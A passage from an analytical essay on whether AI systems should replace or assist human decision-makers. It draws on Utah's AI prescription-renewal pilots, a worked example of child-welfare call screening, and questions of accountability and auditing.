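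Hirmiz rejects replacing clinicians on partly similar grounds. Hirmiz argues that AI has a limited capacity for compassion, recognition, communication, creating trust and respecting a patient's autonomy, and counts all of these among a clinician's duties. These duties matter most at the bedside, so a hospital could let a system identify the tumour and leave a doctor to explain the news and discuss what the patient wants. That would satisfy most of what Hirmiz asks for when the facts determine the right treatment, but not when the right treatment depends on the patient's own values.

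### The case for replacement

*AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) argues that most objections to AI decisions rest on assumptions about humans rather than evidence about the quality of the decisions. Critics assume that only humans are capable of moral and contextual judgement, and that AI is inferior, opaque or hostile. The article replies that modern AI expresses collective human intelligence and ethics because developers train it on curated human decisions. It concludes that AI may already decide as well as the average person in some domains.

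The complaint is fair against anyone who compares AI with an ideal professional. Critics of Doctronic wanted the company to obtain each patient's full medical record, including recent laboratory results, for renewals. Utah's memorandum points out that much ordinary prescribing does not meet this standard. Clinicians covering for colleagues often approve queued refills with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of many drugs using only the pharmacy's own records, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never treated.

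Limited access to care strengthens the case. About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so some of them may get no renewal without AI. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Difficulty in getting a prescription causes only part of this failure (about 30 percent, according to Doctronic's co-founder), so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. Cost also strengthens the case, since Nolla charges about five dollars a month for its app, whereas a visit to a dermatologist typically costs 150 to 300 dollars.

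Hindustan Times makes the same point about India, where a review of 66 studies put the rate of self-medication at 64 percent. An AI prescriber there would often replace an over-the-counter purchase rather than a consultation.

The memorandum notes limits to the comparison. An emergency doctor without a patient's records can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, because the question is whether last year's dose is still right. The state dealt with this partly by excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It proposed further limits for some of the remaining drugs, such as questions about bleeding before each refill of a blood thinner. Limiting what a system may decide is often a better safeguard than having a person hurriedly check every decision.

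*AI on the path to good decisions* adds an argument that it presents as new, that human and AI decisions are inseparable. It argues that people increasingly absorb AI contributions into their own thinking, which makes accountability frameworks obsolete if they need a clear boundary between the two. It recommends frameworks that hold human and non-human agents accountable in the same way.

That describes a doctor who has talked a case over with a chatbot better than it describes Utah's pilots or Allegheny. Doctronic can report how often doctors agreed with its AI because it recorded the AI's recommendation and the doctor's decision separately. Where the two contributions are hard to tell apart, an organisation can choose to record them separately. Equal accountability is also a problem because an AI system cannot itself be held accountable. In practice, the person and the system could be held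 to the same standard of performance, with the company accountable for the system.

A system trained on people's decisions can learn their mistakes. If those mistakes are widespread, a human reviewer will often share them, which makes her less useful as a check. This helps the case for replacement, but less than it may seem, because the system will also be less accurate than its agreement with experts suggests.

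The charge of human-centred assumptions does not apply to every objection to replacement. Complementarity is a claim about the quality of decisions, which evidence can confirm or refute. Susienka grants that AI might decide just as well as humans but still objects to replacing them. To answer her, a defender of replacement has to argue that people are not owed a human decider, or that better decisions matter more than having one.

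### If the system becomes better than the pair

Dorsch and Moll's first premise is that AI systems make unique and expert contributions to decisions. A system that outperformed the professional and AI working together would make that premise easier to accept, but it would make the professional's contribution, which they mostly take for granted, doubtful. In the story of the two hikers, for example, both know something that matters.

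The argument from complementarity would then no longer support having a human decide every case, though it might still support having a human decide some of them. Suppose a county receives 1,000 calls, and in 100 of them the caller says something important that isn't in any database.

| | Tool alone is right | Screener with the tool is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 calls with important unrecorded information | 70 | 90 |
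| 900 other calls | 880 | 830 |
| All 1,000 calls | 950 | 920 |

The tool alone gets 30 more calls right than the pair does. But if the screener decided only the 100 calls where she knew something relevant, and the tool decided the rest, 970 would be right. The tool would still act as a quasi-partner in those 100 cases, and its explanations would help her work out whether her information should change the result.

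The tool could not do this sorting because it has no access to what the caller said. The screener would have to decide when to step in. That makes the scheme fragile, because she could claim on almost any call that the tool lacked context. If screeners stepped in on every call, the county would be back at 920. The county could ask them to name the missing fact, then check later whether decisions based on such facts turned out better than the tool's.

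The responsibility argument would support a different arrangement from the one Dorsch and Deroy describe. Someone would still have to answer for the 900 other calls, but it would no longer make sense to hold a screener responsible for calls she had not decided. The county and the developer would have to take over her share of the responsibility.

Susienka's argument would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on accuracy. But a county that followed it and insisted on a human decision for every family would get 50 more decisions wrong per 1,000 calls than under the sorted arrangement. Some people would think that too many extra errors when deciding whether to open an investigation, but would accept them when deciding whether to take a child away from her parents.

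Explanations would also remain useful, though for different readers. A family that appealed would need to know which facts the result depended on, and so would the official hearing the appeal. Dorsch and Moll designed the RCC template for experts in the relevant field, so designers would have to adapt it for families and test it with them.

Finally, somebody would have to keep checking that the system was still better than the pair, since populations and records change. Random checks can measure how often a system makes common mistakes, but they often miss rare ones. If ten of 10,000 automatic renewals were dangerous, a random check of 5 percent would have about a 40 percent chance of including any of them. Reviewers would also need enough skill to recognise a dangerous renewal, which is harder to ensure once they have stopped making such decisions themselves.
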